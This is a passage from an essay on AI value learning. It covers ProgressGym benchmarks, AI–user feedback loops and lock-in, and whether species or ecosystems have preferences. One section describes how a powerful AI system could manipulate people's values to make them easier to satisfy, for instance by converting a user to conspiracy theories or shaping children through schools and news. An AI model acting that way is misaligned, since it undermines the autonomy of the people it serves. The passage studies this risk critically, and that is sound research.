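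An AI system then passes through the centuries in order, learning from the stand-ins' preferences between pairs of answers. There are three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the system has to stay close to the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries that it hasn't yet seen.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also retrain a human stand-in, and the score measures how close that stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

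Qiu and colleagues compared a system that learns the current century's preferences with two that extrapolate. One projects past changes a century ahead in a straight line, and the other two centuries ahead along a curve. The table gives each approach's best score (higher is better) with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task | Current values | Straight line | Curve |
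|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| PG-Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| PG-Coevolve | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Extrapolating didn't help with PG-Predict, the task it was meant for. However, with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the curve scored 29.5 on that task, compared with 23.3 for learning current values. In PG-Coevolve, both kinds of extrapolation damaged the model so badly that the researchers couldn't score it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

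The models are also doubtful stand-ins for past populations. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any thirteenth-century text, so a "medieval" model may contain a good deal of information about later values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends, and that the mix of sources changes from century to century. The texts also come from people who could write and whose writing survived. As literacy spread, the group of people writing changed, so a trend in the texts could reflect that change even if ordinary people's values stayed the same.

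A more basic objection is that a trend in past values doesn't show that the trend should continue. The Atlantic slave trade grew greatly between 1500 and 1750, and anyone extrapolating from European practice in 1750 would have projected further growth. *ProgressGym* describes its approach as neutral about values because it assumes no direction of progress in advance. Yet PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward closeness to the values of later centuries, which amounts to counting later values as better.

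One could reply that the aim is to learn how moral progress happens, not just to extend past trends. People gave up some practices because they heard better arguments or came to know those who suffered, and a machine might learn to recognise such causes. But conquest and censorship have also changed values, so someone would have to tell the machine which kinds of change count as progress. Qiu and colleagues admit that extrapolation also cannot produce a moral idea that nobody has yet had, and they suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead.

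### Values that the learner helps to shape

A powerful AI system would change the values it was supposed to learn. If its goal is to satisfy whatever people value, it can succeed by encouraging values easier to satisfy, as when a system converted Bob to conspiracy theories. With a population, it can also succeed without converting anyone. If it runs the town's schools and supplies most of its news, it can wait for the older residents to die while new ones grow up content with whatever it provides.

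Safeguards designed for one person don't work well here. One is to ask a person to approve an influence on her both before and after it occurs, but a child who grows up with the system has no earlier adult self who could refuse. Her parents could object on her behalf, but every generation of parents has shaped its children's values, and few people think children should grow up without any influence.

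AI systems and their users could also influence each other in a feedback loop that nobody intends. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI system and a number of users, all estimating the same quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the system, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. They then report back with more confidence, and the cycle repeats.

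Let s be how far the system trusts each user's report, and u how far each user trusts the system, where 0 means ignoring a belief and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false value, with growing confidence, if

number of users × s × u > 1.

With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking could have the opposite effect. The model also concerns a question with a true answer, which many questions of value may lack. Even for those questions, the circle would make widespread agreement poor evidence of what people would have thought without the system.

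The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT and measured diversity by the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over a year, this range narrowed among people using GPT-4 and widened among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could examine.

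Such a shift might only mean that different people had started using the service. To check, they followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures suggested less diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. The data also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which may differ from what they value.

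One proposed remedy is to have the machine learn the values people held just before superhuman AI arrived, perhaps in the late 2020s. That would give one generation lasting control over its successors, and that generation's records would contain few considered views on technologies nobody had yet used. Averaging values over a long period would slow any drift without stopping it. The machine could instead estimate what people would have valued if it had never influenced them. But a world without the machine would differ from ours in many other ways, and nobody could check the estimate against actual behaviour.

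*ProgressGym* presents extrapolation as a way of making that estimate, since the system acts on a forecast of people's values instead of the values it has just influenced. But in the pseudocode for PG-Coevolve, the system learns only from the original historical models, not from the stand-in it has been retraining. A real system wouldn't have that advantage, because once it was widely used, most of the new behaviour it could learn from would come from people it had already influenced.

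## Whether a species has preferences

If an AI system can shape the values it is meant to learn, one response is to look for something in people that changes too slowly for it to influence, such as their biology. A few decades of schooling and news can change people's opinions but hardly their genes, so the values of the human species may look like a safer target than the values of the people alive now.

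"The values of the species" can mean what its members typically want, what natural selection favours, or what the species pursues as a group. These can differ. For example, people typically like sugar, but in a town full of cheap sweets, selection might favour a weaker taste for it because people with that taste would leave more descendants, and the species as a group has no shared aim concerning sugar.

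### What its members typically want

A value learner with better starting assumptions needs fewer examples and does less damage while it learns. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest taking these assumptions from what humans share with other mammals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

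For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each is associated with typical behaviour, such as the distress of a young animal separated from its mother, and most are linked to known regions deep in the brain. The AI system would start with a rough goal structure built on these seven and refine it by studying human behaviour, including literature, films and the internet. Sarma and Hay also propose a test, once the technology allows it, that would apply inverse reinforcement learning separately to videos of humans and of other mammals and compare the inferred goals.

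One of their examples is a household robot that notices the nutritional value of the family dog and cooks it. Suppose the robot has seen the family feed the dog every day. People feed both companions and animals they plan to eat, so the feeding is equally likely under either explanation and doesn't show which is true. If the robot starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of care, because mammals often care for those they live with, it won't cook the dog unless it finds strong evidence that the family plans to eat it.

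But a family on a farm may feed a pig every day and then eat it. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that the line between pets and food can blur there. The pig's owners and the dog's owners have the same seven emotional systems, so the difference in how they treat their animals must come largely from culture, which the starting assumptions leave out.

Sarma and Hay hope that many apparent conflicts of values will turn out to be conflicts between positions people have taken. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, they may really want spice and noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This works when the underlying wants are compatible. Two people who want the same house are rivals because they want the same thing, even though their values don't conflict.

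*Mammalian Value Systems* treats mammalian values only as a starting point, and says that they are not the same as human values. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, goes further by defining human values as humans' evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes they prefer. Some of these adaptations serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others, such as a sense of fairness, are compromises that let people live together.

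Under this proposal, an AI system would learn the details through science, which would require developing evolutionary psychology far beyond its present state, and probably neurology and economics too. The post concedes that much of evolutionary psychology now consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. It also says that evolved moral intuitions supply only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. They rule out killing everybody, but they leave a society free to choose between, say, more individual liberty and more cohesion. Many different utility functions would therefore be compatible with them.

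A commenter objected that human values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to "my tribe", so copying them could be dangerous. The author replied that the definition covers only values shared by the great majority. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because favouring one's own group may be one of the most widely shared human tendencies. The post argues that fairness applies to every member of a society and that world trade has made everyone a member of one society. That view is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the fact that humans evolved in small groups.

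Typical wants also don't describe everyone. Most men are attracted to women, so a learner that used the typical man as its model would have to treat a gay man's choices as errors, although they are not. And people may have a want without endorsing it. The post raises the question of what an AI system should do about a love of sugar and fat that leads to diabetes. For such hard cases, it returns to something like the extrapolated volition it was meant to replace.

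Facts about typical humans are therefore most useful as a prior, which evidence about a particular person can override. The preferences still belong to individuals. Even if nearly everyone fears snakes, the species is not a separate agent that also fears them.

### What natural selection favours

Biologists commonly define fitness by reproduction. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* explains that an animal is fitter the more offspring it contributes. Suppose each moth of one kind leaves 300 young and 1% survive to breed, which gives it a fitness of 3. A darker kind leaves the same number of young, but birds find them harder to see, so 1.33% survive and the fitness is 4. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and breed true, the dark moths will make up about 88% of the population after seven generations.

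Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, weighting each relative by how closely related it is. This explains how a worker ant that never breeds can help spread the genes behind her own behaviour.

None of this requires the moth or the ant to want a high score. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) treats preferences as states inside an organism that represent how much it can expect from an outcome or an action. On this account, animals evolved such states because they help them choose efficiently between actions with different drawbacks and benefits, such as approaching a waterhole when a predator is near. Spurrett adds that animals generally don't represent the biological goals these choices serve. A rat's brain, for example, may represent the value of water but not the value of descendants.

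A reed warbler's preferences can differ greatly from what would increase its fitness. Cuckoos lay eggs in its nest, and a warbler that fails to notice will feed the cuckoo chick for weeks. A value learner watching the bird would correctly infer that it wants to put food into the open mouth in front of it. If the learner assumed that the bird was pursuing fitness, it would have to count every meal as a mistake.

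Humans can understand what fitness is and still not pursue it. People use contraception and adopt unrelated children, and few men make donating sperm a priority. They still act on evolved desires. They want sex, and separately they want to have children, to look after children and to do many other things, and the balance depends on their circumstances. Foragers, who have to carry young ones from camp to camp, tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. Their choices are evidence about this mixture of desires, which does not include a desire for fitness.

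Fitness is also not a fixed target that a species could aim at. Pale peppered moths were the common kind in England until factory soot darkened the surfaces on which they rested. Dark moths then spread, and when the air became cleaner, pale ones spread again, so "selection for fitness" meant selection for one colour and later for the other. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes even when the physical environment doesn't. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can kill its competitors and take over. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote do better. Once the poison is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and after the antidote disappears, a strain that makes both can invade again.

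On this view, fitness measures how strongly an environment favours a trait, and we can't use it to work out what to aim for until someone specifies the environment. A breeder who likes pale moths gives them the highest fitness by choosing them, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

One could reasonably object that natural selection consistently favours survival and reproduction. The moths changed colour because each colour in turn helped them survive and reproduce, much as a program learning Go may drop a tactic that has stopped working while its objective, winning, stays the same. The comparison is partly fair, because reproduction is not an arbitrary description of what selection rewards. But the rules of Go define a winning position in advance, whereas the spread of a variant under selection depends only on how it does against its current rivals, and can leave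 the whole population worse off. For example, a bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their light, but once all the bushes have become trees, they shade each other and each has less energy left for fruit.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also rightly reject the idea that evolution works towards a known objective. They describe survival to reproductive age as a minimal criterion, which very different organisms can meet in an environment that they keep altering. This description somewhat understates the selection pressure on organisms that meet the criterion, because the moth with a fitness of 4 replaces the moth with a fitness of 3 even though both survive to breed.

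If whole species had fitness as their goal, we should at least be able to say which species has done best, but the answer depends on what we count.

| Measure | Leading forms of life |
|---|---|
| Number of individuals | *Pelagibacter*, an ocean bacterium, with perhaps 10²⁸ |
| Total mass | Plants, mostly trees |
| Energy captured | Algae and grasses |
| Energy controlled, counting power stations and engines | Probably humans |

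Evolutionary theory gives no reason to treat any one of these as the correct measure of success. A person would have to choose the measure for an AI system told to promote the success of the human species, and the system would behave very differently if it maximised population size than if it maximised energy use.

### Whether a population acts for its own growth

The remaining possibility is that a species pursues something as a group. The natural guess is growth, and sex ratios are a simple way to test that guess.

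Suppose that in a population of 100 adults, every female has four young, however many males there are. Each young animal also has one father, so the males as a group have the same total number of young as the females.

| Females | Males | Total young | Young per female | Young per male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 360 | 4 | 36 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 1 |

If the population acted for its own growth, it would keep about 90 females and 10 males, much as a dairy farmer keeps many cows and few bulls. But at that ratio, a mother who has four sons can expect 144 grandchildren, while a mother who has four daughters can expect 16. Any inherited tendency to have sons will therefore spread until the sexes are equally common. The reverse happens when there are too many males. The population settles at equal numbers and produces 200 young, when it could have had 360.

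The biologist Ronald Fisher explained even sex ratios this way in 1930. His explanation assumes that sons and daughters take the same effort to raise and that mates come from the whole population. A learner that modelled the population as one agent would have to conclude either that the population was bad at growing or that it placed a high value on males. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the even ratio results entirely from competition between parents.

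The exceptions fit the explanation. In some tiny wasps, young males mate only with females born in the same place, and the mated females then fly away. William Hamilton worked out in 1967 that if n mothers lay their eggs together, selection in the simplest case favours a proportion of sons equal to

(n − 1) / 2n.

The share of sons is close to a half with many mothers, 40% with five and 25% with two. With one mother it falls to zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters, because extra sons would compete only with their brothers. A single mother's brood therefore has almost exactly the sex ratio that produces the most mated daughters. A group can thus look as though it acts for its own growth when none of its members would gain by acting differently.

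A group can also benefit from its members' traits without having evolved traits of its own. George Williams gave the example in 1966 of a herd of deer that may outrun wolves simply because each deer has evolved to run fast to save itself. To show that selection had shaped the herd as a unit, one would need to find something like a division of labour that made sense only as a benefit to the herd.

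### The conditions for treating a group as an agent

Biologists often reason about an animal as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, with its traits as strategies for achieving that goal. The University of Bristol's description of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, calls this "agential thinking". Gardner (2019) observes that anyone who reasons this way has to specify the agent and its goal. The answer matters wherever an animal's interests differ from those of its group.

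Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when the agent can be a group. They begin with an equation by George Price, which splits the expected change in how common a gene is into two parts:

change = covariance of fitness and gene frequency across groups + average covariance of fitness and the gene within groups.

The first term measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them. Suppose there are two groups of ten, where having more helpers benefits everyone in a group but helping reduces each helper's offspring by one.

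| | Helpers at first | Young per helper | Young per non-helper | Helpers among the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 | 5 | 6 | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 42 of 70 (60%) |

The proportion of helpers falls within each group but rises overall because the group with more helpers has far more young. Selection between groups adds 14.6 percentage points, and selection within them subtracts 4.6. This is group selection, but Gardner and Grafen distinguish it from group adaptation, in which selection shapes a group's features for the group's own success. Within each group, non-helpers still do better than helpers.

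To show that groups are adapted, Gardner and Grafen require six links between what selection does and what a group trying to maximise its own reproduction would do. All six hold for individual organisms that maximise inclusive fitness, but whether they hold for groups depends on the kind of group.

| Link | Clones | Competition within groups suppressed | Groups in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, gene frequencies should stay the same | Yes | Yes | No |
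| If all are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all are equally imperfect, gene frequencies should stay the same | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all are equally imperfect, some rare new variant could spread | Yes | No | No |
| If groups differ, genes change in line with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| If nothing is changing and no variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

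Clones pass because they are genetically identical, so selection has no differences to act on within the group. Suppressing competition also makes the second term of Price's equation zero, but does so by giving every member the same reproductive success. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that this encourages cooperation because members who can't gain at their neighbours' expense can do better only by making the group more productive.

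Even so, such groups can fail to reach the best arrangement. Suppose a group's output would double if two members both changed their behaviour, but would fall if only one did. A member with a rare variant for the new behaviour is usually the only one in its group, so it lowers the group's output and the variant dies out. In a group of clones, every member would carry the variant from the start.

Gardner and Grafen also chose the group's goal. They used reproductive success because earlier writers on superorganisms had done so, and they describe the choice as largely arbitrary. Their results show that selection acts as if certain groups had that goal, but not that a group has preferences in the sense that a hungry rat prefers food to sawdust.

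Okasha's condition is less mathematical. He argues that it makes sense to treat something as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits work towards one overall goal. Nearly all of a deer's traits, such as its legs, eyes and stomach, serve its survival and reproduction. Groups seldom have this unity, so he takes organisms to be the standard case of biological agents. He later asked, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), whether such talk of goals describes an objective fact, reflects a human bias or is a useful way of thinking.

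### An ant colony and Homo sapiens

Ant colonies are the groups that most plausibly meet these conditions. *Revising the Superorganism* lists the traditional reasons for seeing insect colonies as individuals: colonies act cohesively, last without merging, develop in stages and, in some species, reproduce as units. But ants are not clones, and the 2009 analysis didn't cover groups already divided into breeders and workers.

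Twyman and Gardner (2026) fill this gap in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*. Their model has many colonies, each with one breeding queen and a fixed number of workers who never breed, so selection acts entirely between colonies. They find that all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony looks and behaves. If the workers have any control, the link between group success and genetic change is meaningful only if they are related to the queen. Otherwise, selection on the colony would not reliably affect the genes that guide the workers.

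The model leaves out the difference between males and females, and in real colonies that difference creates a conflict between the queen and the workers. Female ants develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. If the queen has mated once, a worker is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Selection on the workers therefore favours investing three times as much in new queens as in males, whereas selection on the queen favours an even split. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, workers kill many of the males in colonies whose queen has mated once.

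In many species, workers can also lay unfertilised eggs, which other workers may eat. Gardner and Grafen conclude that such policing can't be a group adaptation, because it is useful only where members can still gain by competing, and in those groups the links fail. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines individuality by how far the members' evolutionary interests coincide, which seems the best way to describe ants. Modelling a colony as one agent is reasonable when studying foraging or nest defence, but misleading when studying how many males it raises.

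Homo sapiens does much worse.

| Condition | Colony with one queen and sterile workers | Homo sapiens |
|---|---|---|
| Members are clones | No | No, apart from identical twins |
| Members can't compete to reproduce | Largely | No |
| Many similar groups compete and leave new groups | Yes | No, there is only one |
| Traits serve one overall goal | Mostly | No |

The lack of rival groups would be enough by itself to rule out preferences at the level of the species. The first term of the Price equation compares groups, and when the species is the group, there is only one, so all selection among living humans happens within it. Species do split and die out at different rates, which may favour some kinds of species over millions of years. But individuals compete in every generation, and the even human sex ratio is roughly what that competition would produce. The species also lacks unity of purpose,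 because its members have conflicting aims. Burglars and locksmiths, for example, develop their skills largely in response to each other.

Defenders of group selection think that Gardner and Grafen ask for too much. Some agree that group selection isn't sufficient for a group adaptation, but deny that all selection within the group has to stop. As Spurrett notes, genes within an organism can conflict too, and some get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. We still consider a mouse an agent despite such conflicts. In *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte re-examine the six links and find two ways of understanding them, with different implications.

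This reply seems right about ants. A colony with a few quarrels over eggs may well be as unified as some organisms, and conditions strict enough to exclude it would reflect the model more than the colony. The reply may even apply to some human groups. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that when selection acts on groups of people, it ties each member's success to the group's and spreads norms and institutions that help the group, whether or not anyone understands why they help.

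But none of this makes the species an agent. If selection between groups did shape human nature, the groups were bands, tribes or nations competing with other groups of humans. The more this selection shaped us, the more we should expect people to cooperate within their own groups and be wary of outsiders. Humanity could still come to act as a single agent through common institutions, as the two fishers did when they formed a cooperative, but we could not learn what those institutions had decided by studying human biology.

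## Whether an ecosystem has preferences

A wood or a lake contains thousands of species along with soil, water and air, so its members have even less in common than the members of one species. People still describe ecosystems as if they had goals, saying for example that a burnt forest "tries" to grow back. A value learner would need to know where a forest ends before it could infer the forest's preferences.

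### Where an ecosystem begins and ends

In 1916 the American ecologist Frederic Clements described a plant community as a kind of organism that is born, grows and matures. On bare ground, one set of plants replaces another until the community reaches the mature "climax" that suits the climate. After a fire, the sequence starts again. Henry Gleason replied, most famously in 1926, that a plant community is only the set of species whose ranges happen to overlap in one place. Each species grows wherever its seeds arrive and the conditions suit it.

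Later evidence mostly favours Gleason. In the 1950s Robert Whittaker counted trees along mountain slopes in the eastern United States and found that species became common and rare at different elevations, mostly without shared boundaries. Pollen in lake mud shows that North American trees spread north at different speeds after the last ice age, so some familiar combinations of trees are fairly recent. But species depend on one another, sometimes completely, and a lake has a clearer edge than a hillside.

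If Clements were right, a researcher could model the whole community as one agent and treat its return to the climax as evidence of a goal. If Gleason is right, the researcher has to draw the boundary, and the choice can change what the ecosystem seems to prefer. Suppose beech grows from 400 to 1,100 metres up a hillside, overlapping with oak below and fir above. After the climate warms, it grows from 700 to 1,400 metres. In a study area that ends at 900 metres, the band of beech shrinks from 500 metres to 200, so the ecosystem seems to prefer less beech than before. In a study of the whole hillside, the band is 700 metres wide both before and after.

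### Candidates for what ecosystems maximise

Some ecologists have looked for a goal function, a quantity that every ecosystem increases as it develops. Alfred Lotka proposed in 1922 that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living systems, as long as some usable energy remains untapped. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton developed this into the maximum power principle in 1955. They pointed out that a very efficient process usually runs slowly. In the simplest case, useful power is proportional to e × (1 − e), where e is efficiency, so power is highest when half the energy is wasted.

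The principle has some support. In 2008 the ecologist John DeLong reported that it usually predicted the winner in published experiments where two species competed. But a species can spread while reducing the total energy the ecosystem captures. Goats released on islands have often stripped the vegetation, leaving fewer plants to capture sunlight, because a goat that eats less leaves more for the other goats.

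Sven Erik Jørgensen's candidate was eco-exergy. Exergy is the work a system could do while coming into balance with its surroundings. Jørgensen estimated it for an ecosystem by adding up the mass of each kind of organism, multiplied by a weight for its genetic information:

eco-exergy = sum over kinds of organism of (weight × mass).

One published list gives algae a weight of 20, fish 499 and mammals 2,127, so a kilogram of otter counts as much as about four kilograms of fish. Jørgensen and his colleagues built lake models in which the plankton's characteristics shifted to whatever gave the highest eco-exergy, and these models reproduced changes observed in several lakes. This is some evidence that the measure is useful. However, plankton that suit a lake better will usually increase its living mass anyway, so the models may have worked for reasons unrelated to the weights.

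Robert Ulanowicz proposed ascendency, which measures both how much energy or material flows through an ecosystem and how specialised the routes are. For each flow from i to j, one calculates

flow × log₂(flow × total flow / (everything leaving i × everything entering j))

and then adds up the results. Suppose 100 units of energy a day pass from algae and reeds to water fleas and snails. If the fleas take all 50 units from the algae and the snails take all 50 from the reeds, each flow contributes 50 and the ascendency is 100. If both animals divide their diet equally between the two plants, all four flows contribute 0.

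Ulanowicz originally expected ascendency to rise as an undisturbed ecosystem matured. When Villy Christensen compared models of 41 aquatic ecosystems in the 1990s, the more mature ones tended to have lower ascendency relative to their size. Ulanowicz later emphasised a balance between specialised routes and spare ones, which help an ecosystem survive shocks. The revision is sensible, but it shows how easily researchers can change a goal function to fit the evidence. Any behaviour fits some reward function, so researchers would need to choose which quantity they expect an ecosystem to maximise before looking at the data.

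Even if some quantity in an ecosystem reliably rose, that would be weak evidence that the ecosystem wants it to rise. A soap film settles into the shape with the smallest area, but few people think it prefers that shape.

### Foxes and rabbits

The basic predator–prey equations describe a very simple ecosystem in which nothing is maximised. Ma and Qian (2014), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Ecology*, write them as

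rate of change of x = x(1 − y)

rate of change of y = αy(x − 1).

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, each divided by its long-run average, and α is a positive constant. Rabbits decline when foxes are more common than average, and foxes increase when rabbits are more common than average. The solutions follow closed loops, and along each loop the quantity

H = αx + y − α ln x − ln y

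never changes. To check this, we multiply the rate at which H changes with each population by that population's own rate of change, and add the results:

α(1 − 1/x) × x(1 − y) + (1 − 1/y) × αy(x − 1) = α(x − 1)(1 − y) + α(x − 1)(y − 1) = 0.

If α is 1 and the rabbits start at twice their average, the loop passes through these points:

| Rabbits | Foxes | H | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.31 | Foxes increase |
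| 1 | 2 | 2.31 | Rabbits decline |
| 0.41 | 1 | 2.31 | Foxes decline |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.31 | Rabbits increase |

H would be lowest, at 2, if both populations stayed at their averages. The ecosystem would move towards that point if it wanted a low H and away from it if it wanted a high one, but it does neither, and H stays at its starting value. A utility function over the two population sizes can't explain the loop as steady improvement either, because it would have to rise all the way round and still end at its original value. The foxes want rabbits and the rabbits want to escape, but neither species wants the cycle.

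Ma and Qian acknowledge that the equations are unrealistic. Suppose we add crowding, so that the rabbit population grows more slowly when it is large because grass runs short, and keep the balance point at (1, 1). The rabbits' growth rate per head becomes 1 − y − c(x − 1), where c measures the crowding. H then changes at a rate of −αc(x − 1)², so it falls until both populations reach their averages. The ecosystem now minimises H, however small c is, but it would be strange to conclude that crowding has given it a goal.

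### What competing species minimise

Around 1970, Robert MacArthur found a more striking case in a model where several species compete for resources that grow back. The community settles at the point where a certain function of the species' population sizes is lowest. *Variable habitat conditions drive species covariation in the human microbiota* describes this as the point where the consumers use the resources most effectively, which sounds very much like a shared aim.

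Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, show that the same point also minimises the disturbance to the environment among points where no species could still increase. Suppose grass and clover would each settle at 10 if nothing ate them. Hares grow at a rate of 2 × grass + clover − 12, and voles at grass + 2 × clover − 12. Each animal depletes the plants in proportion to what it gains from them, so grass settles at 10 − 2 × hares − voles, and clover at 10 − hares − 2 × voles.

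In this example, the disturbance is half the sum of the squared distances of the two plant levels from 10. MacArthur's function is half the sum of the squares of the plant levels, plus 12 for each animal. It can be read as unused plant production plus the energy the animals need to maintain themselves.

| Animals present | Grass | Clover | Disturbance | MacArthur's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
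| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 3.6 hares | 2.8 | 6.4 | 32.4 | 67.6 |
| 2 hares and 2 voles | 4 | 4 | 36 | 64 |

Voles can invade when only hares are present, because the voles' growth rate is then 2.8 + 12.8 − 12 = 3.6. After they arrive, disturbance rises and MacArthur's function falls by the same amount, since the two always add up to 100 here. An observer using MacArthur's function might conclude that the community was becoming more thrifty, while one measuring disturbance might conclude that it was becoming more destructive. Both descriptions fit the same feeding behaviour, so that behaviour can't show whether the community aims at thrift or destruction.

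Marsland and colleagues extend the result to every model in which species affect one another only through their shared environment and those effects are symmetric. The effects in the example are symmetric because an extra hare slows the voles' growth by 4 and an extra vole slows the hares' growth by the same amount. More generally, the effects need to match under at least one way of measuring each species' abundance.

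Laboratory data suggest that the condition can hold at least approximately. Marsland and colleagues reanalysed experiments from the 1980s in which two species of tiny aquatic animals fed on two kinds of algae. Symmetry here requires each animal's maximum carbon intake to be the same from either alga. Growth measurements supported this for one species. The other grew less well when one alga was very dense, apparently because the algae interfered with its feeding. The researchers could therefore test the condition for that species only indirectly, at low densities.

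Many ecosystems aren't symmetric. For example, one bacterium may release waste that feeds another and get nothing in return. Marsland and colleagues can still describe the final populations as the minimum of a function by treating the waste as part of the outside food supply. But the size of this correction depends on the final populations, so the function can't be specified exactly until they are known. A computer can find the function and the populations together by repeated approximation, which is useful for prediction. But because the function depends on where the community ends up, it is poor evidence that the community was aiming for the minimum.

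The community may also never settle. Blumenthal, Rocks and Mehta (2023), in *Phase transition to chaos in complex ecosystems with non-reciprocal species-resource interactions*, vary the correlation between how much a species benefits from a resource and how much it depletes it. At a correlation of 1 they recover MacArthur's model. In very large communities, chaos begins when the correlation falls below

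√(number of surviving species / number of resources not exhausted).

With 64 species living on 100 resources, the threshold is 0.8. Below it, populations jump unpredictably between high and low numbers, and no optimisation principle describes them, though smaller communities may still stabilise. Whether a community minimises anything therefore depends on how closely each species' diet matches its effect on the food supply. Like an economy's representative agent, a single objective for the whole community exists only when its members meet special conditions.

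### Daisyworld

Neither of these models keeps something steady while conditions change, which is the feature that makes some organisms look most purposeful. James Lovelock had proposed that life on Earth does this for the whole planet, and critics objected that living things would need foresight or planning to do it. In 1983 he and Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet with only black and white daisies.

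Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and can't grow below 5°C or above 40°C. Black daisies absorb more sunlight, which warms them and the planet. White daisies reflect more, which cools them and the planet. When the star is dim, black daisies do better because they are warmer than their surroundings, so they spread and warm the planet. As the star brightens, white daisies take over and cool it. Watson and Lovelock's equations, with their simple approximation for local temperatures, give these results:

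| Star's brightness | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 100% | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 120% | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 58% |

The planet gets slightly cooler as its star gets brighter. A researcher who recorded only the brightness and the temperature might reasonably infer that the planet prefers about 22°C. The hypothesis that the planet is trying to stay near that temperature does well on the device-or-agent test, because it is short and predicts well.

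The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a different answer. Suppose white daisies still kept themselves cool but released a gas that warmed the planet. A system aiming at a steady temperature would then produce fewer white daisies under a bright star. But the heat would still favour white daisies, and their spread would make the planet hotter, which would favour them further until it became too hot for any daisy. The original planet stays mild only because the trait that cools a white daisy also happens to cool the planet.

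### Goals and by-products

In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen distinguished a system's genuine goals from by-products, the incidental effects of what its parts do. He thought that only the goals could give the system interests. A plant has goals of its own, such as growing towards the light, but an ecosystem's apparent goals, such as recovering after a fire, are by-products of plants and animals pursuing theirs. Cahen allowed an exception if selection had acted between whole communities, but mainstream evolutionary theory gave little reason to expect that.

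One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether something happens because of the result it brings about. White daisies spread under a bright star because they keep themselves cool. They would spread just as well if their effect on the planet were too small to notice, so the planet's steady temperature is a by-product.

The best reply is that the steady temperature also helps to explain why any daisies are left. A planet whose daisies made the heat worse would soon have no daisies. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has argued that persistence of this kind could count as a form of natural selection, even without reproduction. This may explain why the systems we observe tend to be stable. But by the same reasoning, hard rocks would have the goal of resisting erosion, so persistence is a weak basis for attributing goals.

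Cahen's exception can occur, at least in a laboratory. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew plants in pots of soil and used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next round. They did the same with the smallest plants, and the two lines of soil came to differ in how well plants grew in them. Each soil community was selected as a whole for its effect on plants, but the preference for large plants was the experimenters'.

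Cahen's distinction must not rest on the idea that ecosystems are merely mechanisms. *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* points out that if understanding a mechanism ruled out having ends, humans might turn out to have no ends either. An argument based on the daisies' failure to regulate the altered planet avoids this problem, because it concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. A person who learned that her white roof was heating her house would repaint it, whereas the daisies do not make a comparable adjustment.

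### Mattering without wanting

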